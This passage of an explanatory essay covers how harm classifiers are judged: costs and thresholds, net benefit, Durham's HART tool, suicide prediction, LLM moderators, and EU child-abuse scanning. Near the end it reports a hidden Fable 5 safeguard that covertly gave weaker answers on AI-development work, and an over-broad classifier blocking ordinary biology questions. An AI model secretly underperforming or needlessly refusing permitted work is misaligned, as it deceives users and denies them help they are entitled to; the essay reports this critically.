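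The formula assumes that acting on a harmful case prevents all of the harm, which is rarely true. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless inquiry, but an inquiry prevents only half of the harm, the threshold rises from 5% to 9%. If the inquiry prevents a fifth of the harm, the threshold is 20%, and even a minor inquiry is no longer worth making on the flag alone.

The 15% is also an average over all flagged cases, and some will have scored much higher than others. Where scores are available, it is better to apply the rule separately at each level of risk. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) does this for four groups of patients, counting a miss as four times as bad as a needless treatment. In the lowest-risk group, one patient in ten is ill, so treating all ten gives a loss of 9 and treating none gives a loss of 4. In the highest-risk group, five in ten are ill, and the losses are 5 and 20.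 Treating only the two highest-risk groups gives the lowest total loss.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) notes that this link between costs and threshold holds under perfect calibration, when scores match the actual probability of harm. Suppose an agency considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm and therefore acts on cases scored at 5%. If only 2% of those cases are really harmful, it is in effect treating a miss as 49 times as bad.

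Bista and colleagues propose matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The weakest signals go to an analyst and stronger ones to a specialist. The system blocks an email by itself only if no more than about 0.5% of legitimate emails would score that high, and the block is reversible. Their limits control the share of legitimate emails that each response affects, but you would still need the base rate to know whether most blocked emails were harmful.

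### The accuracy paradox

A classifier can be less accurate than doing nothing and still prevent a great deal of harm. Here are three policies for the same 100,000 cases, where a false alarm costs one unit:

| | Misses | False flags | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nobody | 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Use the classifier | 100 | 4,950 | 95% | 6,950 | 5,050 |
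| Flag everybody | 0 | 99,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, using the classifier does about a third as much damage as flagging nobody, although it makes five times as many errors. The two policies tie when a miss is 5.5 times as bad, the same ratio as before. Flagging nobody is more accurate, but it is the better policy only for someone who considers a miss less than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

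In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can get a better result than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy is improper at most thresholds doctors would use. With a threshold of 5%, for instance, a developer could raise a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 99% by dividing every risk estimate by a number so large that nobody reached the threshold, but the estimates would be badly wrong and the classifier useless.

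Tests of AI models also often ignore severity, counting a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

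### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives a classifier one false-positive rate and one sensitivity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. The running example is one point on such a curve, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. A classifier that guesses at random stays on the diagonal.

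The curve shows which combinations of sensitivity and false positive rate are available, but as Russell points out, it does not determine which is best. That depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, one extra percentage point of false positives means 990 more false alarms. To make up for them, the lower threshold has to catch about 50 more harmful cases, which is five percentage points of sensitivity. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the curve rises by at least five points of sensitivity for each point of false positives.

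The area under the curve, the measure of ranking that Allegheny County reported for its screening tool, summarizes all of this in one number. It does not depend on the base rate, the costs or whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Van Calster and his co-authors illustrate the last point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its area under the curve was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not change that figure, but doctors who followed the new estimates would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

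Some researchers conclude that the area under the ROC curve is misleading when harm is rare, and they prefer to plot precision against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They say the area is worth knowing because it measures how well a model ranks people, though no value of it is enough to make a model useful. They also object that the alternative leaves out the people whom the model correctly does not flag. Their defence seems right in general, but someone planning a review team's workload will still want to know the precision.

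### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the costs back in. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 for judging medical tests. For n cases and an action threshold p, it is

(true flags / n) − (false flags / n) × p / (1 − p).

The last factor is how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the factor is 1/20, so the 4,950 false flags cancel out 247.5 of the 900 true ones. That leaves 652.5 per 100,000, a net benefit of about 0.0065. Using the classifier is as good as finding about 650 harmful cases with no false alarms. The net benefit is zero for flagging nobody and −0.0395 for flagging everybody.

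A decision curve plots net benefit against the action threshold, so people who weigh false alarms and missed harm differently can each look up the net benefit at their own threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". For the fixed flag in the example, net benefit falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at about 15%, the flag's precision. Anyone who would act only at a higher risk than that is better off without the classifier.

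Like the total cost in the table, net benefit takes the cost ratio as given and adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. It can also mislead when researchers average it over people with different thresholds. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains that such averages assume people's thresholds are unrelated to how well the model works for them. This assumption is unlikely to hold. For example, patients who expect less from a treatment may also need to be at higher risk before they accept it. Reading the curve at one threshold at a time avoids the problem.

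### Durham's choice of errors

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, openly built a classifier that gave some errors more weight than others. It developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with criminologists at the University of Cambridge and began using it in 2016. For each person under arrest, HART predicted whether they would commit a serious offence in the next two years (high risk), only a lesser one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Custody officers could consider the forecast but made the final decision. The force used HART mainly to help choose people for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution and was open to people at moderate risk but not high risk.

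The tool consisted of 509 decision trees, each a series of if-then questions about things like age and past offences. Each tree voted for one of the three forecasts, and the forecast with the most votes won. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, said in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that "not all errors are equal." According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), the relative weight of the errors was a policy choice that the force made before the tool was built, with senior officers involved. They preferred what they called cautious errors, in which the forecast was too high, to dangerous errors, in which it was too low.

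Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, ran the tool on 14,882 custody records from 2013 and compared the forecasts with the next two years of arrests:

| | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast high | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Forecast moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
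| Forecast low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| All | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

Overall, 63% of the forecasts were right, and there were about 2.3 cautious errors for every dangerous one. That ratio depends on the base rate and on how well the tool works, as well as on how the force weighed the two kinds of error, so it does not mean that the force treated a dangerous error as 2.3 times as bad as a cautious one. In the running example, a classifier that makes sense when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm produces almost 50 false alarms per miss.

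The makers' best-known figure was that the tool was 98% accurate at avoiding the worst error, which is to forecast low risk for someone who then commits a serious offence. The figure is correct in the sense that only 2.4% of the people forecast as low risk went on to commit a serious offence. But only 12% of all the people in the data did so, so calling everybody low risk would have been 88% accurate by the same measure. The tool also forecast only 53% of the serious offenders as high risk. It put most of the others in the moderate group, where they would have been eligible for Checkpoint.

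Urwin argues that the tool became more cautious on the new data. The ratio of cautious to dangerous errors rose overall, from 1.9 in the data used to build the tool to 2.3 in the new data. But for errors about serious offences, which mattered most to the force, the ratio fell from 2.8 to 2.2 in her own table. Weighting one kind of error more heavily when a tool is built does not keep the balance of errors constant once conditions change.

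Her case studies also raise doubts about what counted as a miss. She examined three of the 108 cases of the worst error. All three people had later been arrested for grave offences, including rape and arson with intent to endanger life. The police took no further action in two of the cases, and a court acquitted the third person. Some or all of them may still have done serious harm, but the data recorded arrests rather than the harm that was the reason for weighting misses so heavily.

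In *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, the campaign group Fair Trials objects to the weighting as "deliberate over-estimation" of people's risk and points out that a high-risk forecast excluded people from rehabilitation. The group obtained figures showing about 3,300 high-risk assessments between 2016 and 2021. It says those people were probably prosecuted as a result, though the force has not released the data that would confirm this.

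The 2013 results partly support the objection. More than half of the people forecast as high risk later committed only lesser offences, so they belonged to the group Checkpoint was meant for. Since about a third committed a serious offence, the rule for action justifies excluding everyone with a high forecast only if wrongly admitting a future serious offender is at least twice as bad as wrongly excluding someone else. Many people would accept that ratio, but accuracy figures cannot show whether it is right, because it is a judgement about rehabilitation and public safety.

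Fair Trials is less convincing when it compares the tool to flipping a coin. It cites the tool's 53.8% accuracy in the later live trial, but the tool chose among three categories, not two. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* calculates that random guesses in the right proportions would have been right 41% of the time in the 2013 data. A better criticism is that the tool was hardly more accurate than the custody officers it was advising. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the officers were right 52.2% of the time in the same trial.

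Michael Barton, the force's chief constable, defended the tool at a Law Society hearing, saying the main reason for using it was to keep people on Checkpoint from going on to commit serious crimes, the Law Gazette reported. Urwin acknowledged that deliberately overestimating risk raises ethical questions but doubted that officers could avoid the worst error as reliably as the tool. The force later stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and to meet legal and ethical requirements.

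### Who should set the costs

The man deciding about a biopsy will suffer from either mistake, so his own preference is a good reason to choose one threshold over another. In policing, a false alarm harms a suspect and a miss harms a future victim. The police suffer from neither in the same way, though they may well be blamed for a miss. Russell argues that this gives agencies an incentive to intervene too much, because many small harms to separate people attract less attention than one terrible crime. That is a good reason not to let the agency alone choose the threshold, even if its officers know most about the work.

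A programmer shouldn't end up deciding by accident how to weigh the two errors, either. Russell notes that a popular software package weights them equally by default. Its "balanced" option gives rarer classes more weight, which in the running example would make a miss count 99 times as much as a false alarm. Neither weighting is based on a judgment of how much harm each error does. Russell also found validation reports on tools for young offenders that gave overall performance without examining false alarms or misses.

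People who judge risk without a classifier still have to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. When Durham's officers made their own forecasts for 888 arrests without seeing the tool's, they rated 6% of the people as high risk, while the tool rated 15% as high risk. The officers may have had different information or weighed the mistakes differently, but it is hard to tell because nobody had written down their weights.

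Russell wants agency leaders, front-line workers and the communities affected to discuss the weights together. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018; co-authors include Urwin and one of the tool's developers) proposes a checklist that asks police forces to justify any precautionary approach to misses. Both proposals would make the choice public, but people may still disagree after a long discussion. Even specialists with similar training disagree. Van Calster's team describe clinicians' thresholds for advanced surgery on a possible ovarian cancer as ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5.

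People often don't need to agree on the cost ratio to agree on a policy. In the running example, acting only on the flagged cases is best for any ratio between 5.5 and about 940. People who put the ratio at 10 and at 100 can therefore support the same policy, but people who put it at 2 and at 20 cannot, because 2 is below that range.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies this approach to the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial points system. It finds how bad a false positive must be, relative to a miss, for judges' own decisions to be preferable to following the points system alone. For new violent crime, judges did better if a false positive was at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss, so even someone who thinks a miss is two and a half times as bad as a false positive should prefer the judges. For missed court dates, judges did better only if a false positive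 was at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss.

If the disagreement does affect the decision, a milder response may resolve it. Two people who disagree about whether a 15% risk justifies detention may both accept a phone call, because a call harms an innocent person much less.

Some objections apply whatever the ratio is. Fair Trials holds that punishing people for predicted behaviour is incompatible with the presumption of innocence, and it wants to ban the tools that make these predictions. Oswald and colleagues would let police experiment with such tools, but they also think some decisions affect people so seriously that algorithms should not influence those decisions at all.

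## Measured error rates: past records and running services

Researchers usually measure a harm classifier's errors by running it on past records whose outcomes they already know. Companies that run classifiers every day can also count the mistakes they discover. Past records are better for estimating misses, while figures from running services reflect the conditions in which people use flags.

### Suicide prediction on past records

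*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Average specificity, the share of harmless cases that a classifier does not flag, ranged from 91% to 95%, so average false-positive rates were 5% to 9%.

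The 82% comes entirely from case-control studies of self-harm. In these studies, researchers pick a group of people who harmed themselves and a group who did not, often of about the same size. A cohort study covers everyone in some population, as a hospital using the model would have to. In the cohort studies, sensitivity was 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, so the models missed more than half of the people they were meant to find.

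Case-control studies can also make precision look far too high. Edgcomb's 2023 study, one of the 53, covered 600 children in American emergency departments. Nearly half the children had harmed themselves, and 90% of the flags were right. The flag's likelihood ratio was about 10. Spittal and colleagues estimated a yearly self-harm rate of 2.1% from the cohort studies. At that rate, a flag with the same likelihood ratio would be right about 18% of the time.

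The reviewers used Bayes' rule to work out the precision of a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the averages of 6.5 to 9.9 that they found:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

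The last two rows describe the same kind of patient. Precision is higher in the last row only because further self-harm is eight times as common as suicide.

Even the 66% is optimistic for a ward deciding what to do this week, because harm is less likely over a shorter period. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the models typically achieved, precision would fall from 58% over the year to 30% over the four weeks.

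Some of the misses result from the choice of threshold. When a study gave results for several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores, because it is common in this field. A model in Bentley's 2025 study, which the review included, flagged more patients and caught 70% of those who harmed themselves, but its false-positive rate was 13% and only about 2% of its flags were right.

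Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to be useful for screening patients or deciding who gets intensive treatment, and that they do no better than the older questionnaires. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering all of them effective follow-up care. This conclusion depends on more than the error rates. They cite a simulation in which contacting flagged patients was cost-effective if the test had a sensitivity of at least 17% and a specificity of 95%, and talking therapy was cost-effective from a sensitivity of 36%. The average model in the cohort studies would meet both standards. They reply that many people below the threshold would also benefit from care but would get none. This argument is strong if a hospital can afford to help everyone, but weaker if it has to choose whom to help.

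### A more favourable review

A month later, a team based mainly in Oxford reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well in external validation, a test on data not used to build the model. One, OxMIS, estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death in the 90 days after a medical or mental health appointment.

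The two reviews mostly agree about how well models rank patients. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median area under the curve of 0.81 in external validations, and Spittal and colleagues also describe this kind of accuracy as good. But Seyedsalehi and colleagues checked whether the predicted risks were about right, while Spittal and colleagues checked how many flags were right. A model can correctly give each of 100 patients a 2% risk, but if the hospital flags them all, about 98 will be false positives.

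The Simon models for suicide deaths overestimated risk by a factor of two to four for patients above the 99.5th percentile of predicted risk. A hospital that flagged only its highest scores would therefore be using the models where they were least reliable. OxMIS also overestimated some higher risks, but in one of its two validations only 1.3% of patients had a predicted risk above 5%.

Both teams rated most of the underlying research as poor. Only 14 of the 167 models had an external validation, and the only two validations with a low risk of bias were of OxMIS. Some of the faults are serious enough to make a model unusable. For example, several research teams gave their models data from up to the moment of a suicide attempt, which a clinician could not have when making a prediction. Spittal and colleagues judged just three of their 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

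The Oxford review is therefore good evidence that a few models can estimate risk reasonably well in new patients, but not that the typical published model can. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that pessimism about prediction is not evidence-based, but researchers had tested only seven of the 167 models for net benefit, which weakens their case for using the models.

### AI models as moderators

Tests of AI safety classifiers usually start from a set of examples that people have already labelled. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark from July 2026, combined seven such sets, took about 200 items from each and made roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models then had to decide whether to flag each item. Two small open models had opposite problems:

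| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 68% |

Llama misses few harmful items because it flags nearly everything. Its flag is about 1.1 times as common on harmful items as on harmless ones, so it is almost useless as evidence of harm. OLMo's flag is stronger evidence, being nearly 5 times as common on harmful items, but a platform relying on it would leave up more than half of them. Both models are now old. For comparison, Hu also tested a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, which flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

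The six models were also overconfident. On average, they gave their answers a 94% chance of being right, but only 74% were. Hu corrected much of this by fitting one number per model to make its probabilities less extreme, which cut the calibration error to between a sixth and a third of its original size. The correction changed no flags, so every false positive and miss remained.

Low confidence was still useful for finding mistakes. When Hu set aside the half of the items that a model was least sure about, the error rate fell on average from 26% to 15% on the remaining half. A platform could send the uncertain half to human reviewers, but a large platform could not review half of all its posts.

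These figures depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) reports that rephrasing the policy in Hu's test changed some false-positive rates by as much as 48 percentage points, though a model nearly always remained more prone to the same kind of error. Weng and colleagues found similar instability in models that judge images. When they asked seven models the same question in 15 ways, the probability of harm that a model gave to a single input typically had a standard deviation of 16 to 30 percentage points.

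### When a threshold moves to new data

An operator who wants to limit false positives usually chooses a threshold on labelled examples and then applies it to new cases. Weng and colleagues tested how well the limit holds. They set thresholds so that each model would flag at most 5% of the safe images in one dataset, UnsafeBench. On other UnsafeBench images, the models flagged an average of 5.4% to 6.0% of the safe ones, depending on how the team combined the prompts. On a second dataset, HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds produced false-positive rates of 16% to 17%.

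Calibrating the probabilities with labels from the first dataset did not help, and false-positive rates on the second dataset were still 17% to 20%. Like a threshold, a calibration learned on one set of cases can be wrong for another.

For a service that screens a million harmless images a day, an increase from 5% to 17% means 120,000 more false flags a day. But the experiment is a harsh test because the task also changed, from judging whether an image is unsafe in UnsafeBench to judging an image together with a written question in HoliSafe-Bench. A service that sets a threshold on one month's images and applies it to the next month's would probably see a smaller change. Still, the phishing filter that Bista and colleagues tested exceeded its 1% limit fourfold on emails drawn from the same collection.

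They also state that the guarantee of their alternative method weakens when new legitimate mail stops resembling the old. If the two differ by 5 percentage points on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, a 1% limit becomes a 6% limit. But nobody knows in advance how large the change will be.

An operator can detect a large failure without labelling anything. If about 1% of cases are harmful and the classifier suddenly flags 17% of all cases, at least 16 of every 17 flags must be false positives. Smaller changes are harder to spot, and a sudden rise in real harm could look similar at first, so Weng and colleagues recommend checking every threshold on the data the classifier will screen.

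### Child-abuse detection in Europe

The European Union requires some companies to publish error rates for a classifier in daily use. EU privacy rules normally bar email and messaging services from scanning private messages, but a temporary exception lets them look for child sexual abuse if they report on the results. The European Parliament rejected an extension of the exception on 26 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council adopted regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*, 2026). The exception was due to expire on 3 April (HowTheyVote.eu, *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). In late July the member states adopted a new version that lasts until 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning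 regime until 2028*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the companies' figures for 2024:

| | What the company counted as an error | Out of | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm as abuse | 1,834 flagged items | 0.54% |
| Meta | items restored after an appeal | 1.5 million items acted on | 0.12% |
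| Yubo | cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action | all cases flagged as grooming | 13% |

The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that Meta's system is the best. Google's figure covers only matches with known abuse material. Yubo, a social app, was looking for new images and for adults grooming children, which is much harder because there is no list to match against. Meta's figure depends on whether users complain.

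Users appealed against about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. That is 0.12% of all the decisions but 2.3% of those appealed. If the other decisions were wrong at the same rate as the appealed ones, the overall error rate would be about 20 times the published one. They may well have been wrong less often, since innocent users have more reason to appeal. But some innocent people won't appeal, especially after an accusation of this kind. The reversals are evidence that at least some decisions were wrong, but the total number of errors can't be calculated from them.

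LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, which it calculated as zero reversals out of zero appeals. Microsoft said it did not have enough data to calculate a rate.

Suppose a service flags 1,000 messages and its reviewers reject 50 of them as harmless. The service then acts on the other 950, of which 40 are also harmless, and ten of the 40 users appeal successfully. Counting only the flags that reviewers rejected gives an error rate of 5%, and counting only successful appeals gives about 1%. The actual error rate is 9%, because 90 of the 1,000 flags were wrong. If the police then find that 500 of the 950 messages are relevant under criminal law, someone might also claim that 47% of the reports were wrong.

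### What the German police receive

Germany provides a real example of that last calculation. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which passes them to the police in the country concerned. Germany's interior ministry, federal police and commissioner on child sexual abuse said in a joint press release that 205,728 reports arrived in 2024 and that 106,353 of them (52%) were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share was about 50% in 2023, based on the 89,336 relevant reports listed in a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025) and the total that Germany gave the Commission.

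The other 48% are not all false positives, because a classifier may correctly match an image that breaks a platform's rules or American law but not German law. Sweden also told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. The German figures cover more than the messaging services under the EU exception, so nobody can use them to check the companies' own error rates.

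A relevant report doesn't always lead to a separate investigation. Holger Münch, the head of the federal police, said that his agency passed on cases to state authorities about 16,000 times from the 2024 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is only 8% of the number of reports, but it doesn't measure precision, because several reports can concern one user, as Sweden also pointed out, and the police cannot trace every suspect. The police still have to review every report, and Münch's officers are struggling with the workload. For planning that workload, the 52% and the 16,000 are more useful than the companies' error rates.

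### The effect of scale

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child abuse material. That is 0.00027%, or about one item in 370,000. With so little harm to find, a false-positive rate that sounds tiny can ruin a system. If all 26,000 items really were abusive, different false-positive rates would have these effects:

| False-positive rate | False flags in a year | Share of flags that would be wrong |
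| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 27% |
| 1 in 50 billion | fewer than 1 | almost none |

The last row gives the estimated upper limit on the chance of a coincidental match by PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for matching known images. The Commission takes this figure from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by computer scientist Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. It doesn't cover every kind of error. Microsoft reported reversing decisions about 34 items, and Google's reviewers rejected ten of its matches, far more than coincidence at that rate would produce. Wrong entries in the databases and looser matching are more likely explanations.

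The first row is close to what the Commission reports for a classifier that looks for new material. Thorn, which makes the classifier, says operators can set it to a precision of 99%, and the Commission takes this to mean a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the items are abusive. At Microsoft's base rate, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong in nearly all its flags. It might be very useful for sorting files police have seized from a suspect, but it could not scan everybody's email on its own.

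Yubo's figures involve a similar confusion of terms. The Commission reports an "accuracy rate" of 87% for the company's grooming detector, but explains that this means moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags. This is the detector's precision, which does not measure how much grooming it missed.

### Meta's estimate of wrongful removals

A labelled sample of decisions, unlike a set of appeals, includes cases where the user never complained. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company uses such samples to estimate how many posts it wrongly removes. The company measures precision separately for each kind of harm, works out the number of wrongful removals in each and adds them up.

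The separate calculations matter because Meta removes far more spam than anything else. If it removed 200 million spam posts with 99% precision and 8 million violent posts with 80% precision, it would have wrongly removed 2 million posts as spam and 1.6 million as violent. Overall precision would be 98.3%, and anyone who applied that figure to the violent posts would estimate about 140,000 mistakes instead of 1.6 million.

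The measure includes mistakes by human reviewers as well as by classifiers, so it describes the whole removal process. It can also rise while precision stays the same, because Meta removes more posts. Meta's page defines the measure but gives no values. However, the company's published precision implies that about 10% of removals were wrong in 2025, compared with 0.12% in its report to the Commission. The two figures cover different content, and child abuse material may be easier to identify than most. Still, a gap that large is a good reason to distrust error rates based on appeals.

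### Fewer blocked biology questions

Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier broad for Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, to leave a wide safety margin around dangerous requests. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Retraining in August cut biology fallbacks, Anthropic's term for switches to a less capable model, by about 85% in its own tests.

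For users, this is a real improvement. Somebody who wants help with a blood test result is now much more likely to get an answer from the model they chose. But a count of fallbacks combines correct flags and false positives, so a drop could mean fewer of either. Suppose that there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 30 of them on dangerous requests, and 150 afterwards:

| | Fallbacks | Dangerous requests stopped | False positives | New misses | Precision |
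| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | | 3% |
| After, if the classifier improved | 150 | 30 | 120 | 0 | 20% |
| After, if it became too permissive | 150 | 10 | 140 | 20 | 7% |

Fallbacks fall by 85% and precision rises in both cases. The cases differ only in the number of misses, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests, which makes the worst outcomes less likely but is consistent with many different miss rates.

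The definition of an error also changed. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier blocks something outside its rules, and it rewrote those rules before retraining the classifier. The rules still cover questions about virology and toxicology, since the answers could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic therefore counts a flag as correct when a virologist's ordinary question triggers a fallback, even though answering it would have caused no harm. False positives counted this way show how well the classifier follows the rules, but not whether the rules are too broad.

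Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September, but it doesn't give the rates. It also says the classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so something the user didn't write can trigger a switch to another model.

Users can see these fallbacks and report mistakes. Goldman describes another safeguard in Fable 5 that was originally hidden. When it detected work on advanced AI development, the model would give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but made the safeguard visible after researchers objected. If it had stayed hidden, few users would have known there was a mistake to report, and a count of complaints would have made the classifier look almost perfect.

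### The missing misses

None of the companies' figures for child-abuse detection includes misses. The EU rules require figures only for false positives, so a company could improve its published error rate by flagging less. Google told the Commission that it monitors how much abuse its tools fail to detect, but the Commission's report gives no figure.

Misses can also increase without changing the published error rates, because those rates leave out abuse that nobody scans for. Reports to NCMEC about European chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. Abuse on those services is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year. NCMEC attributes part of a wider fall in reports to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning for abuse.

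Suicide researchers can report sensitivity because death registers and hospitals record what happened to patients whether or not a model flagged them. Most operators learn the truth about only some cases, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have offended if released. Moderators seldom look at posts that nobody has flagged or reported, so the harmful ones go into the records as harmless. If a company then retrains its classifier on those records, the classifier will learn to miss the same kinds of post.

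Selective labels can distort false-positive rates too. Bista and colleagues point out that a company's confirmed legitimate emails are those that the filter cleared, an analyst checked or a customer vouched for, so they are not a random sample of its legitimate mail. A filter that rarely flags these emails may wrongly flag a much larger share of the rest.

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the cases that the classifier did not flag. A small sample is enough if harm is fairly common. At Microsoft's base rate, though, a random sample of 100,000 items would probably contain no abuse, even if none had been removed beforehand. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because reviewers who find no harm in n random cases can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that fewer than one unflagged item in a million is harmful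 takes about 3 million labels.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose a classifier has correctly flagged 2,000 harmful cases and left a million cases unflagged, 10,000 of which scored just below the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of those 10,000 and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 50 harmful cases in the first sample and one in the second. Scaling each sample up to its group gives 500 misses near the threshold and 990 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 2,000 out of 3,490, or 57%.

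That estimate is rough because most of the misses in it are extrapolated from a single case. One harmful case in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with about 25 to 5,500 misses among the low scores, which puts sensitivity somewhere between 25% and 79%. This range still rules out values such as 5% and 99%, which were possible before the review, and the reviewers now know that they need to check more of the low scores.

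Random sampling is sometimes too intrusive. Reading randomly chosen private messages would intrude on thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and investigating randomly chosen families would be worse. An agency can often check predictions by waiting for outcomes that someone will record anyway. A company can also test its classifier on harmful examples it already has, though this measures only how well the classifier finds the kinds of harm that people have thought to include.

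Better sampling still wouldn't show how flags affect the people who receive them. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded studies of how models affect clinicians' decisions, and Hu measured errors on items that no person would review. Google and Yubo treat their reviewers' verdicts as the truth, so their figures can't show whether the reviewers were right. A clinician might use a flag with a precision of 17% to help patients who would otherwise go unnoticed, or might neglect patients who aren't flagged. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without flags.

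## Laboratory experiments: how people respond to flags that are sometimes wrong

When a driver pulls over because the oil warning light comes on, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* calls this compliance. When she doesn't check the oil because the light is off, it calls this reliance. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If people responded that way, lowering the threshold for a flag should make them slower to react to flags but more trusting of unflagged cases.

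### Alarms that cry wolf

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this idea on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. When the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a key. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no help, and the other three had an alarm:

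| Alarm | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms in the other 40 trials | Average time to respond to a true alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |

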